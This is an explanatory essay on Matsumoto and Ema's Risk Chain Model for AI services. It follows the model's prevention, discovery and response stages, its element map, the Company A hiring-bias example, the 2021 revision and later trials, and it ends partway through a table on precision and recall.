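# Analysing AI failures as risk chains of prevention, discovery and response

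## What a risk chain is and where the method comes from

Risk-chain analysis is a method for working out how an AI service could cause harm and where people could step in to stop it. An AI service here means an AI model together with the software, organisation and people around it. The analyst takes one harmful outcome and lists, in order, what would fail to prevent it, what would keep people from noticing it and what would keep them from correcting it. Takashi Matsumoto and Arisa Ema, researchers at the University of Tokyo, published the method in 2020 as the Risk Chain Model, or RCModel. Matsumoto also worked for the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, and part of the method comes from auditing.

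Suppose a company uses an AI model to help screen job applications. The developers trained it on past applications, most of them from men, and it now rates women lower than it should. Recruiters see each verdict without the reasons for it. Nobody compares the results for men and women, and the developers have never warned recruiters that the model may underrate one group, so the bias continues for months. One recruiter eventually becomes suspicious, but the company never settled who may overrule the model, and the other recruiters are used to following its verdicts, so the rejections keep going out. These failures form a risk chain. Better-balanced training data might have broken it at the prevention stage, regular comparisons by sex at the discovery stage, and a clear right to overrule the model at the response stage.

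### Scenarios, factors, controls and the three stages

The example simplifies one that Matsumoto and Ema (2020) work through in *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* for an imaginary global firm, Company A. They call the harmful outcome a risk scenario. They don't formally define the term, but each of their scenarios briefly states something that could go wrong, such as the model making wrong predictions for people of a particular sex, age, race or region, or recruiters depending on it so heavily that they miss its mistakes. Risk factors are the weaknesses that allow a scenario to happen. A control is a measure against a risk factor, such as balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data.

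The English text uses "factor" and "component" loosely. The Japanese original, *AI サービスのリスク低減を検討するリスクチェーンモデルの提案* (松本 and 江間, 2020), from the same two authors a month earlier, has a separate word for the parts of a service that may become risk factors, 構成要素, roughly "constituent elements". For example, data balance is an element of any service that learns from data, even when nothing is wrong with it, but it becomes a risk factor when the training set is made up mostly of men.

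Matsumoto and Ema sort the risk factors of a scenario into three stages:

- Prevention: "factors that do not prevent risk".
- Discovery: "factors that fail to discover the realization of risk". The English table of factors has "Detection" at the head of this column, but the stage is the same.
- Response: factors "that are not adequately addressed when risks are identified".

Each stage is named after what should have happened, but the entries under it are failures. For example, an analyst would list biased data under "prevention".

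The English wording of the third stage is misleading because it suggests that the factors themselves go unaddressed. In the Japanese, 対応 (response) covers the factors that keep people from dealing properly with a risk even after they have discovered it. The English table also mislabels the first response factor as "consensus", repeating an entry from the discovery column. 松本 and 江間 list "human autonomy" there, meaning that the recruiter depends too much on the AI's judgement, and the main text of the English version is consistent with this.

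The analyst uses the stages to work out what comes before what. The risk chain is a line that joins the factors in the order they become apparent. In the Company A example, it passes through eleven elements, from the balance of the data to the recruiter's final decision. Matsumoto and Ema add that a chain may run in more than one direction, may branch, and need not begin with the technology, which leaves some room for critics who doubt that failures form chains at all.

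### The map: three layers and 38 elements

The analyst draws the line on a map of 38 elements. Matsumoto and Ema arrange these in three layers and divide each layer into smaller groups.

| Layer | Groups, with the number of elements in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | AI model (4), data (2), application (2), system environment (5) | 13 |
| Service provider | Code of conduct (5), operation (6), communication (4) | 15 |
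| User | Understanding (4), action (2), user environment (4) | 10 |

In the AI system layer, data balance concerns bias in the data, robustness is resistance to noise, and traceability means that someone can check afterwards what the system did. The service provider's elements include transparency, which means showing people the information they need, and consensus, which is agreement between provider and users on matters such as how accurate the service is and who makes the final decision. The user's elements include proper use and controllability. Controllability means that the user has some option besides accepting what the AI produces.

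"User" here means only a direct user of the service. In the hiring example, the user is the recruiter, and the applicant, who bears the harm, is outside all three layers.

The list of elements came from the AI ethics guidelines of the time. Matsumoto and Ema drew on ten documents, including guidelines from the Japanese government, the OECD, the European Commission, Singapore and China, and found that the same term had different meanings in different documents. The Japanese guideline included traceability and explainability under "transparency", the European one added communication, and Singapore's framework treated explainability and transparency separately. These differences made it very hard for a company to tell which guideline to use.

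They therefore sorted the vocabulary by who has to act. For example, they split explainability into interpretability and understandability. Interpretability is a property of the AI model, and means that it can output the basis for its judgement. Understandability is the service provider's job, and means that an ordinary person can follow what appears on the screen. A developer can fix interpretability without changing understandability.

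They did not regard the list as final, and wrote that new incidents or new technology might add elements or move them. The list seems to have changed slightly almost at once. The appendix to the Japanese original has 37 elements, nine of them for users. The English appendix has a tenth user element, "limitation", which covers restrictions that keep users from choosing a wrong option.

### The problem Matsumoto and Ema wanted to solve

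By 2020 there were many principles for trustworthy AI, and several public bodies had turned theirs into questionnaires. The European Commission's pilot assessment list had 129 items. Matsumoto and Ema saw two drawbacks in using this material as a simple checklist. Important risks differ between services, so a company that works through every item may lose sight of the few that could seriously hurt someone. The work also costs money, perhaps enough to cancel out the benefit of the AI service.

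A checklist also treats its items one at a time, but a single harm usually has several sources. An unfair result can come from bias in the data, the algorithm or the person who reads the output. Measures against one risk can also make another worse.

Matsumoto and Ema describe Google and Facebook as collecting the data, building the models and running the services themselves, which lets them choose the best point at which to act. In Japan the data provider, the model developer, the company that runs the computing environment and the service provider are often different firms. None of them controls the whole chain, and the firm that deals with the public may know little about how the model was developed. Matsumoto and Ema therefore wanted a map that all these parties could look at together. This explains why the map gives so much space to matters that have nothing to do with machine learning,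 with 25 of its 38 elements belonging to the service provider or the user.

### Layered defence and the four checks on fictitious sales

Matsumoto and Ema drew the idea of spreading protection over several points from two existing practices. The first is layered defence, which is common in computer security and often explained with psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In this model, every safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. Matsumoto and Ema also cite the US National Security Agency, whose strategy calls for countermeasures in people, technology and operations. Their own three layers closely match this strategy, since they describe the AI system layer as "technology" and the service provider layer as "operation", though they do not say that the layers come from it.

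The other practice is Japan's system of internal-control reporting, known as J-SOX after the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under J-SOX a company looks at the processes behind its financial reports, asks what could go wrong in each, and puts controls in place. Matsumoto and Ema take the scenario in which somebody books fictitious sales. Four checks stand in the way, one at each step of a sale:

1. When an order arrives, staff check the customer's credit.
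2. When the goods go out, they confirm that the transaction is real.
3. When the company records the sale and sends the bill, they confirm that the customer has inspected and accepted the goods.
4. When the company collects the debt, they check the balance still owing.

None of these checks is reliable alone. An invented customer might pass the credit check with forged papers, and an unpaid bill could still reveal the fraud months later. The fourth check can detect the false sale, but only after it has entered the books.

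Like the accounting case, the RCModel begins with one named scenario and places modest controls at several points instead of looking for a perfect one. Matsumoto and Ema do not ask for a control at every point, since some will cost too much or prove impossible, for example where data on a particular community are hard to get. They advise choosing the controls that reduce the risk most and are easiest to manage. The accounting case is simpler in that a single company runs all four checks, whereas the controls for an AI service may belong to several firms.

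### The 2021 revision

The 2020 version was soon revised. According to 諸角 (2021), *データを活用したビジネスにおけるリスクマネジメント手法の考察*, a master's project report at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), the results varied greatly depending on who did the analysis, and it was hard to decide which countermeasures should come first. Both problems are understandable, because Matsumoto and Ema had told analysts to rank scenarios by impact and likelihood without specifying what the impact was on.

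The revision's answer was impact on what the service is supposed to achieve. Matsumoto and Ema went through 30 use cases with experts and classified the aims and risk scenarios they found (*Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services*, 2021). One case, which 諸角 retells, is a factory that automates its production line. Its aims are to maintain inspection quality, to inspect faster and so produce more, to spend less on inspection staff, and to meet the company's social responsibilities. A risk scenario is anything that would defeat one of these aims.

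The University of Tokyo published the new version in June 2021 as the *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0*. It has five steps: define the service's values and objectives, examine the scenarios that could obstruct them, draw a chain for each important scenario, choose controls along the chain, and divide the roles among everyone involved. The table compares the two versions.

| Part of the method | 2020 paper | 2021 guide |
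|---|---|---|
| Where scenarios come from | Guidelines, past incidents, group discussion | Values and objectives of the service |
| How to rank them | Impact and likelihood | Impact on the values and objectives |
| Map | Three layers, 38 elements | The same |
| Stages | Prevention, discovery, response | None named |
| Chain | Joins risk factors in the order they become apparent | The same rule, but the sample chain numbers controls |
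| Last step | Choosing controls | Dividing roles among those involved |

Both versions use the Company A hiring service, but they number its risk scenarios differently. The 2020 version has seven scenarios, and R001 is about unfair predictions for particular groups. The 2021 version has sixteen, with R001 about judging the model's performance correctly for each type of job and fairness moved to R013.

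The Japanese edition, the University of Tokyo's *リスクチェーンモデル（RCModel）ガイド* (2021), does not name the stages either, so their absence is not a result of translation. They can still be identified in the sample chain for the new R001, which has nine numbered controls. The first five are prevention. The service provider sets a suitable target for each type of job, and the next four controls secure the staff, the computing environment, the data and the models. Recruiters then feed back real hiring results, the IT department keeps usage logs and the personnel department validates each model, and these three controls would reveal a fault. The ninth control, retraining the model, is the response.

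It is less clear whether the revision resolved the original complaint. 諸角 thought the outcome would now depend less on the analyst because the objectives set the priorities, but did not base this judgement on a trial in which several people analysed the same service. The JAIST report later adapts the RCModel to data services, and there 諸角 still lists as an open problem whether people who approach the scenarios from different viewpoints would reach similar results.

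Later material follows the 2021 pattern. The University of Tokyo's *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022), a case file on cancer diagnosis, repeats the five steps almost word for word. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (Ito and Ito, 2024) describes how the electronics company NEC used the model in staff training. It too begins with values and objectives, counts 38 elements and names no stages, though its sample chain of nine elements looks much like the 2020 one with a few links removed. Version 1.0 is still the guide on the web page of the University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group*, alongside eleven fictional case studies from 2021 and 2022.

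An analyst who wants the three stages therefore has to take them from the 2020 paper and add them to the later procedure. The two fit together well enough, because the analyst can use the objectives to choose which scenarios to build chains for and the stages to order the factors in each scenario.

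## Describing the service and writing its risk scenarios

The analyst begins by writing down how the service works. The University of Tokyo lists five things to record: the purpose of the service, a diagram of the system, the algorithms and data, the division of roles between developers and users, and how the developers build the model, including how often they retrain it. 諸角 describes a list from the 2021 revision that also includes the service's output. The analyst uses this record to work out what the service is supposed to achieve. If some of its aims conflict, someone has to decide which come first. The university advises doing all this while the service is in trial or development, and returning to it when the business or the law changes.

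### How Company A screens applications

Company A uses its model in the first round of selection, when recruiters have only written applications to go on. Matsumoto and Ema describe the service in enough detail to follow one application through it:

1. An applicant, either a new graduate or someone in mid-career, sends in an application form known in Japan as an entry sheet.
2. A recruiter loads the sheet into the model through a web browser.
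3. The model returns "pass" or "fail" and highlights the keywords that most affected the result.
4. The recruiter makes the decision, using the model's verdict as reference information, then gets the approval of the head of personnel and tells the applicant.
5. The recruiter's decision goes into the training data, and the company retrains the model daily.

The AI development department trained the first version on past entry sheets from Company A and its overseas group companies, each labelled with whether the applicant had passed. The sheets contain sensitive personal information, and the head of personnel is responsible for them. The service doesn't connect to outside systems. Recruiters see highlighted keywords, whereas in the earlier simplified example they saw no reasons for a verdict. The highlighting doesn't explain why a word counted for or against an applicant.

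Company A's target is a precision of 70%, which means that 70% of the people who pass the screening should go on to receive a job offer. Matsumoto and Ema leave out recall, the usual companion to precision, because the company lacks the data for it. In standard terms the two measures are:

- Precision = people who passed and got an offer ÷ everyone who passed.
- Recall = people who passed and got an offer ÷ everyone who would have got an offer if the company had interviewed all applicants.

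The company doesn't interview the people it rejects, so it never learns how many of them would have succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 pass and 70 of those get offers. Precision is 70%, which is the target. If 30 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have earned an offer, recall is 70 out of 100, or 70%. If 210 of them would have, recall is 70 out of 280, or 25%, but precision is still 70%. Most of those 210 could be women, and the service would still meet its precision target.

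A second figure of 70% determines whether each day's new model goes live. The developers test the model by cross-validation, checking it against past applications held back from training. If its "correct answer rate" is below 70%, the old model stays in use. The company also keeps versions from the past year. The rate seems to be the share of all verdicts, both passes and fails, that match the labels, which is a different measure from precision. If recruiters had rejected 80% of past applicants, a model that failed everybody would score 80% and go live automatically. The labels also come from the recruiters' decisions, so a recruiter who simply accepts the model's verdict trains the next model to repeat it.

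The division of roles changed between versions of the case. In 2020, the AI development department was the service provider and the personnel department was the user. In the University of Tokyo's later case file, the AI department is only the developer, Company A's personnel department provides the service, and individual recruiters across the group use it. This changes who has to act. For example, warning recruiters that the model tends to underrate a particular group was the AI department's job in 2020 and is the personnel department's job in the case file. The later chart lists the applicant as a "data provider" with no tasks.

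### Where the scenarios come from

For the second step, Matsumoto and Ema suggest three sources of risk scenarios: the general risks in AI guidelines, past incidents that damaged trust in AI, and discussion among people from different fields, such as technology, legal affairs and sales. They pair the guidelines' concern that AI may judge some groups too harshly with the recruiting tool that Amazon reportedly abandoned because it discriminated against women. They also pair the concern about improper use with a Microsoft chatbot that began making offensive remarks after a user fed it discriminatory ones.

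In the Company A case, five of the seven scenarios cite the Japanese government's AI guidelines, and the other two came from whoever evaluated the case. A well-known Japanese incident could have supplied another. Kudo, Arai and Ema (2020), in *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting*, discuss the Rikunabi scandal of August 2019, in which a recruitment company turned out to have sold students' data to its clients. None of the seven scenarios quite fits this. The closest concerns a leak of personal information, but the company passed the data on deliberately.

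Scenarios can also come from earlier analyses. In their classification of 30 AI services, Matsumoto and Ema noted that the important risks depend on a service's purpose, training data and algorithms, how far people intervene, and what its users are like. The first step records most of these, so an analyst can use the description to look for similar services and borrow their scenarios. However, a borrowed list may leave out harms that only the people affected would think of.

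### From seven scenarios to sixteen

The seven scenarios of 2020 appear in order of priority, from unfair predictions down to leaks of personal data. Matsumoto and Ema give no scores for impact or likelihood, so a reader cannot tell whether unfairness came first for its impact or its likelihood. They warn that the scenarios and their order may change if a company uses the same AI differently.

The 2021 version puts service requirements between the objectives and the scenarios. For example, one of Company A's objectives is to maintain and improve the quality of the people it hires. This requires accurate predictions, useful feedback from recruiters and an ability to adapt when circumstances change. The analyst then asks what could stop each requirement from being met. Recruiters might give inaccurate feedback, or the company might start hiring for an occupation that was not in the model's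 training data.

The table shows where the sixteen scenarios of 2021 came from. The numbers in brackets are those of the 2020 list.

| Objective | Already in the 2020 list | New in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain and improve the hiring level | Tiny differences such as punctuation change the verdict (R006); recruiters rely too much on the AI (R002); recruiters give inaccurate feedback (R004) | Nobody can assess performance correctly for each type of job; predictions get worse; false applications pass; hiring needs change; new occupations appear |
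| Reduce the cost of recruitment | None | Operating costs are too high |
| Provide the service to group companies | Group companies differ too much for the AI to work well (R005) | Improvement comes too slowly after accuracy falls |
| Social responsibility, including fair recruitment | Someone sells the phrases that earn a pass (R003); predictions are unfair to a group (R001); personal data leak (R007) | Someone uses verdicts for another purpose; a leaked verdict harms a person's reputation |

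The revised list keeps all seven original scenarios and adds nine. Seven of the new ones concern performance, cost or speed, which matter to a company but which ethics guidelines may not cover. The description of the service hardly changed between the two versions, so the list must have grown mainly because the search method changed. The length of a list is therefore a poor measure of how risky a service is.

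A weakness of the 2021 ranking is that it leaves out likelihood, so a rare event that would ruin an objective could rank above a smaller problem that happens every week. The case file marks whether each scenario involves uncertainty in the AI, changes in its environment or the actions of users, but again gives no scores.

Eleven of the sixteen scenarios get a risk chain. The five without one are excessive cost, slow improvement and the three about misuse or leakage of data. The university doesn't explain the choice, though it may have thought ordinary access controls and legal compliance were enough for the data scenarios. The data scenario about using verdicts for another purpose comes closest to the Rikunabi scandal, so the university includes this kind of harm in the later list but doesn't analyse it. The text of R016, on leaks of personal data, mistakenly repeats that of R001 in both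 the 2021 guide and the later case file.

### Wording a scenario so that someone could discover it

Matsumoto and Ema give no rule for wording a scenario, but the discovery stage requires each scenario to name something that people could notice. Otherwise, the analyst can't list the reasons why people might miss it.

The 2021 fairness scenario, "Unfair forecast results for a particular group", is a poor example of a risk scenario. Suppose a recruiter finds that the model passed 30% of men and 20% of women. One colleague might say that the scenario has happened, and another might reply that the men had more experience. Until they agree on what counts as finding the problem, they can't list the reasons someone might miss it.

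A better wording would be: "In one hiring round, the service passes a smaller share of women than of men with similar qualifications." Discovery now means that somebody groups the applicants by qualifications, compares the pass rates and sees the gap. The analyst can then look for possible obstacles. Perhaps the company doesn't record applicants' sex, deletes the verdicts after a week, or has never assigned anyone to compare them. The team still has to agree on what "similar" means and how large a gap matters, but it can do this before the service starts.

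The wording also has to suit the data the company holds. Company A can compare pass rates, but it can't see how many rejected applicants would have earned an offer. A scenario about those applicants would describe a real harm, but the company could discover it only by interviewing some of the people the model had rejected.

Some scenarios give a cause but no outcome. The 2021 version of R005 includes only recruiters' excessive reliance on the AI. The 2020 version also included the result, that recruiters miss the AI's mistakes and make bad final decisions. The 2020 version is better because relying on the model does no harm when the model is right. Overreliance is also a risk factor in the 2020 fairness scenario, so the 2021 version turns a step in one chain into a separate scenario.

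R001 of the 2021 list, in which nobody can assess the model correctly for each type of job, is already a failure of discovery. To discover it, the company would have to recognise its own inability to detect problems with the model. The analyst could instead name a possible consequence, such as months of recommendations for engineers who then fail their interviews.

### Who should write the scenarios

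Most of the evidence on the choice of participants comes from two small trials in 2022. The first took place in Kashiwa-no-ha, a district of Kashiwa, near Tokyo, where residents were designing services that would use AI cameras. Developers alone cannot adequately judge whether such a service will cope with changes in the town, treat residents fairly, keep them safe and have their agreement, according to *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー Risk Chain Model Practice 「柏の葉アーバンデザインセンター(UDCK)での市民とのまちづくりワークショップへの活用」* (2023), the University of Tokyo's record of a webinar about the trial.

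*Risk Framework for the Use of AI Services Driven by Citizens Themselves* (Matsumoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which ran from May to September 2022 in a "living lab", a place where residents develop and try out new technology with specialists. Thirteen residents, workers and students took part. They spent three days on lectures and exercises, including a practice session with the RCModel, then split into three groups. Each group needed at least four people, one to play each of the three layers and one to lead the discussion.

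The groups chose their own services. Group A planned an app that would recommend dog-walking routes, so that dog owners and people who dislike dogs could avoid one another. Group B wanted to read people's expressions and show on a map where events were lively. Group C designed public signs that would display good and bad points of the district, such as flowers in bloom or a damaged road. Participants wrote possible harms on sticky notes and sorted them into scenarios, with help from researchers and staff of local management companies. For the later work on controls, they had 47 cards with suggestions from earlier case studies.

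Matsumoto and colleagues then sorted the scenarios into six categories from a book on trustworthy AI. They also used the "responsible" category for economic losses and dissatisfied residents.

| Category | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Robust | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Private | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Responsible | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
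| Transparent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All scenarios | 5 | 9 | 6 | 20 |

No group wrote a scenario that fell under "transparent". Matsumoto and colleagues still judged the lists comprehensive because some of the controls dealt with transparency, such as telling people where the cameras are. This argument is weak because a broad list of remedies doesn't make the list of harms complete. But the missing category may not be a serious gap. A lack of transparency usually causes damage by hiding some other harm, so it often belongs among the risk factors. If so, counting categories is a poor way to judge whether a list is complete.

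The trial gives some support to using mixed groups. Matsumoto and colleagues credit eight of the twenty scenarios to residents' particular knowledge and two to experts, with one scenario counted under both. For example, residents' knowledge led group A to think of routes that might bring dogs too close to the many children who live in the area, and group B to worry that people might feel forced to attend events. A data scientist pointed out that someone could add noise to the camera images to make a rival event look dull. The scenario counted under both was a failure to keep up with changes in the streets.

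Seven scenarios came from residents alone and one from an expert alone, while the remaining eleven have no particular source. Since everyone was working together, these figures only show who raised a point first, and the others might have thought of it too. Matsumoto and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a living lab tend to be well informed and motivated, and that the method still needs a way to hear from the less vocal majority.

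The second trial was part of the staff training at NEC and ran from April to July 2022. According to the University of Tokyo's *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー Risk Chain Model to Practice 「NECアカデミー for AI での人材育成プログラム」*, the record of a webinar that December, four trainees worked in pairs. The pair from banks analysed an imaginary AI service for screening mortgage applications, and the pair from the air-conditioner maker Daikin analysed one that predicts faults and plans maintenance. They attended four workshops: an introduction, then one each on their services, scenarios and chains.

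The Daikin pair's scenarios are numbered up to 11 and the bankers' up to 15. Many came from the trainees' own industries. The Daikin pair considered sudden extreme weather, which might lead the AI to send too many repair staff to one area. The bankers included the social duties of a financial institution. They also had a scenario in which the AI becomes a black box. This would probably have come under "transparent" in Kashiwa-no-ha, but the bankers merged it with their fairness scenario and drew a single chain for both, which suggests they too found it hard to treat opacity as a separate harm.

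The trainees' comments are more informative than the number of scenarios. One Daikin trainee said that both members of the pair were best at seeing the user's side, but that one came from repairs and the other from factory maintenance, and each knew things the other didn't. The same trainee thought an AI developer would have deepened the analysis. One of the bankers wanted to add a branch manager, a system administrator and an internal auditor. An NEC manager who mentored a trainee said that project leaders tend to list risks from experience, and that the model might help them notice risks outside their experience. Another NEC employee asked when a company should stop adding scenarios.

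NEC judged the programme by interviewing the trainees and mentors afterwards. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* concludes from these interviews that the workshops helped people recognise risks they might otherwise have missed. However, the interviews can only show that the trainees felt the workshops helped. To test whether they did, NEC would have needed to ask the trainees to list risks before introducing the model, or to give the same task to a similar group without the model.

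### Does the list depend on the analyst?

諸角 faced this problem when applying an adapted RCModel to two plans that the Japanese government had published as examples of "super cities". City A would use volunteer taxis and a local electronic currency to help elderly residents get to hospital. City B would offer tourists combined transport services, cashless payment by personal identification, and health monitoring through wearable devices. 諸角 worked out the risks from the published outlines, and cautions that the real problems might differ.

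The City A analysis produced sixteen scenarios, and 諸角 concluded that another person could easily have produced a very different set. People also disagreed in principle about the order of events, because a business manager, an engineer and a user notice a risk at different times. A separate analysis from each position would take more work and might lead to countermeasures that didn't fit together.

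For City B, 諸角 therefore tried to make the result depend less on judgement by dividing the service into smaller parts, writing down as many scenarios as possible without ranking them, and linking each scenario to every element that seemed relevant. The elements with the most links would then get attention first. The three parts of the plan produced 45 scenarios, too many to draw on one map, so each part got its own map.

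諸角 expected this method to give more consistent results, but an analyst who splits one scenario into two can double the number of links to the same elements without any change in the danger. A minor problem with many causes can also outrank a severe one with few. 諸角 accepts that a large number of links may not mean a high priority, and adds that experience has the greatest influence on which scenarios people find. With the longer lists, analysts therefore need judgement to divide up the scenarios rather than to rank them.

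Neither 諸角 nor the two trials of 2022 can show how much the RCModel contributes. In Kashiwa-no-ha and at NEC, no comparison group worked on the same service without the model, and the evaluations relied on interviews and qualitative scoring. The model's developers were also involved. Members of the university's team advised the residents, Matsumoto helped to evaluate their scenarios, and Matsumoto and Ema took part in the NEC workshops. Matsumoto also chaired the public discussion in which the NEC trainees gave their opinions of the model.

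A fair test of the RCModel would give the same service description to several groups, only some of which used the model, and ask outside judges to assess the scenarios without knowing which group wrote them. It would also vary who was in each group, to separate the effect of the model from that of the people using it. No such test seems to have been published. Until then, a company could have two groups write scenarios separately and compare their lists before deciding which scenarios to analyse with a risk chain.

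## Sorting risk factors into prevention, discovery and response

Once the company has chosen a scenario, the analyst looks for the weaknesses that would let it happen, matches each one to an element on the map, and then sorts it under prevention, discovery or response. Matsumoto and Ema demonstrate this sorting for only one scenario, R001 of the 2020 list, in which Company A's model makes wrong predictions for people of a particular country, region, race, gender or age. They find eleven risk factors but describe each in only a line or so and don't explain why it belongs in its stage.

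### A test with three questions

The analyst can sort a factor by imagining that someone has repaired this one weakness and left the others alone:

1. Would the repair make the harmful outcome less likely to arise? If so, the factor belongs to prevention.
2. If the outcome has already arisen, would the repair help someone notice it? If so, it belongs to discovery.
3. If someone has already noticed the outcome, would the repair help them put it right? If so, it belongs to response.

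The third question assumes that discovery has succeeded. A clear right to overrule the model is useless until somebody suspects the model, but it belongs to response because it matters from then on.

How a factor is sorted depends on what counts as the outcome. In R001 the outcome is a wrong prediction, which exists before the recruiter decides anything. A recruiter who overrules a wrong "fail" therefore corrects the outcome, and anything that keeps the recruiter from doing so is a response factor. If the scenario were that Company A rejects qualified women, the same recruiter would be preventing the outcome. The analyst therefore has to use the same outcome for the whole table.

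### The eleven factors of the hiring case

Data balance is a prevention factor because the training data affect every judgement the model makes. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *A Risk-based Approach to AI Services* (2022), which records a public discussion of the Company A case, gives the example of a company that has not actively recruited women, so its model will probably favour men. It also mentions that a model may have too little data on foreign applicants in Japan. More applications from foreigners would fix that weakness, at least in part, but more applications from women won't help much if recruiters unfairly marked most of them "fail". An analyst should therefore list the two weaknesses as separate risk factors, even though both belong to the same element.

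Matsumoto and Ema use generalization, the other prevention factor, to mean bias in the algorithm, although the term normally means how well a model judges cases that weren't in its training data. For example, the model might treat membership of a mostly male sports club as a sign of a good engineer. Correcting this bias would change the model's judgments.

Repairing any of the five discovery factors would leave the model's verdicts as they were, but would make a bias easier to see:

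- Interpretability (AI system): nobody knows the basis for the AI's judgement. If the screen showed that the name of a women's college had counted against an applicant, a recruiter might suspect bias. Company A's highlighting would mark the name without showing which way it counted.
- Traceability (AI system): nobody can check the AI's verdicts afterwards. One rejected woman proves little, so anyone looking for bias needs records of many verdicts to compare.
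- Fairness (service provider): the provider hasn't made clear what a fair judgement must take into account, and people apply very different standards. Two recruiters could look at the same gap in pass rates and disagree about whether anything is wrong.
- Transparency (service provider): the provider has no way to make visible a tendency to judge a particular group negatively.
- Consensus (service provider): the provider and the recruiters haven't agreed on the points that need care, so recruiters don't know what to look for.

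Where fairness belongs is debatable. The developers might have built a fairer model if they had agreed on a clear standard before training it, which would make fairness a prevention factor. But Matsumoto and Ema's entry is about people who judge by different standards, and giving recruiters a common standard doesn't change what the model predicts.

The four response factors all concern the recruiter. Under human autonomy, the recruiter depends too much on the AI, and so may follow a verdict even after learning of the bias. Under controllability, the decision-making process is unclear, so nobody corrects a discriminatory verdict. Under proper use, the recruiter doesn't select fairly when making the final decision. This entry almost repeats the scenario, and would be more useful if it gave a reason, such as the recruiter having no time to read the applications the model rejected.

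Expectation is the hardest of the four to place. Matsumoto and Ema's entry for it is that recruiters won't judge fairly unless they know that the model tends to judge a specific group negatively. Making recruiters aware of this sounds like discovery, but the entry is placed under response. That fits only if someone else, such as the provider, has already found the tendency and the recruiters haven't taken it in. The placement therefore implies that discovery ends as soon as anyone notices the problem. A safer rule would be that discovery ends when the knowledge reaches someone who can act on it, since a bias known only to a developer may continue for months. That rule would move expectation to discovery.

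The English table mistakenly repeats the discovery entry for "consensus" where the entry for human autonomy should be. The layer label shows the mistake, because the table assigns this second "consensus" to the user, while the map assigns consensus to the service provider. Anyone who uses only the table will miss overreliance on the AI, which is a serious omission in a service where a person is supposed to make the final decision.

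### How one element can serve two stages

The second "consensus" is a mistake, but an element can properly appear in more than one stage, because the analyst sorts risk factors and one element can give rise to several. The table shows some possibilities for Company A.

| Element | Risk factor in one stage | Risk factor in another |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Discovery: the provider and recruiters never agreed which groups to watch | Response: they never agreed who may overrule the model |
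| Traceability | Discovery: the company keeps no results by sex, so nobody sees a gap | Response: the company deletes rejected applications, so nobody can read them again |
| Human autonomy | Discovery: recruiters trust the verdict so much that they never read the application | Response: a recruiter suspects a mistake but follows the verdict anyway |
| Interpretability | Prevention: developers can't see before release that the model relies on a stand-in for sex | Discovery: recruiters can't see this once the model is in use |

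The fixes also differ. If a company kept excellent statistics on pass rates by sex but deleted the applications, it would discover the bias without being able to help the people it had rejected.

### Reading the empty cells

The eleven factors can also be sorted by stage and layer in a table. This version follows Matsumoto and Ema's main text, including its placement of human autonomy.

| Stage | AI system | Service provider | User |
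|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Data balance, generalization | (empty) | (empty) |
| Discovery | Interpretability, traceability | Fairness, transparency, consensus | (empty) |
| Response | (empty) | (empty) | Human autonomy, expectation, controllability, proper use |

Five of the nine cells are empty. Every prevention factor lies in the AI system and every response factor lies with the user, as if only developers could prevent the bias and only recruiters could correct it. An empty cell may mean that the analysts looked there and found no weakness, or that nobody looked. In Company A's case it isn't hard to find a plausible entry for each:

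- Prevention, service provider: the provider lets a new model go live after checking one overall score, without comparing the results for different groups.
- Prevention, user: recruiters' own unfair decisions become the labels from which the model learns.
- Discovery, user: each recruiter sees only a small share of the applications and has nowhere to report a suspicion.
- Response, AI system: the company keeps a year of old models, but all of them learned from the same biased records, so going back to one doesn't help.
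- Response, service provider: nobody has the authority to suspend the service, and there is no procedure for re-examining applicants whom the company has already rejected.

The last gap matters most because only the provider can take the model out of use for every group company at once, while a recruiter can only overrule one verdict at a time. But suspending or retraining the model doesn't reverse its earlier rejections. If the bias began in January and the company suspended the service in July, applicants unfairly rejected during those six months would remain rejected. A complete response therefore needs one measure to stop further harm and another to repair the harm already done, and the published example has neither on the provider's side.

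The English list of elements makes this cell easy to overlook. In the Japanese original, 松本 and 江間 define agility as including the response to incidents, safety as including the handling of errors, and usability as including a switch to human operation. The English definitions are "Agile process for development", "Harmless" and "Easy to use", so an analyst who reads only these has little reason to look for response factors in the provider's layer. Translation can't be the whole explanation, though, because 松本 and 江間 had the fuller definitions and also left the cell empty.

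The University of Tokyo's later case file shows how to fill part of this gap. When the model's accuracy falls, the provider investigates the cause, switches to another way of working and retrains the model. The provider and recruiters agree beforehand that recruiters will screen by hand if retraining takes too long. None of the eight controls in the file's fairness scenario provides for such a switch, though Company A could presumably also use manual screening when the model is biased. Neither chain includes a review of past rejections.

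The fairness chain in the case file also drops interpretability, traceability and human autonomy. The eight elements it keeps were all in the 2020 version. The university may have thought the usage logs in other chains were enough, but someone who read only the fairness chain wouldn't learn that the company needs records to find a bias.

In the Institute for Future Initiatives' record, the data analyst Yosuke Motohashi suggests two other responses. An algorithm could correct each applicant's score for a known bias, or the company could adjust the whole pool so that the final numbers of men and women are nearly equal. The score correction would go in the AI system's response cell. Both responses work best if the company finds the bias before it sends out the results.

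The table also has no place for the applicant. In its 2021 guide, the University of Tokyo gives "claims when disadvantages occur" as an example of self-defence, a user element, but the user here is the recruiter. A rejected woman's complaint could help the company discover the bias and could oblige it to respond. An analyst could include her by adding a fourth column for people affected by the service.

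### A discovery gap that the precision target hides

Company A can meet its 70% precision target even if recall is low, and recall may be low for only one group. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 100 in each group are qualified, meaning they would get an offer if interviewed.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
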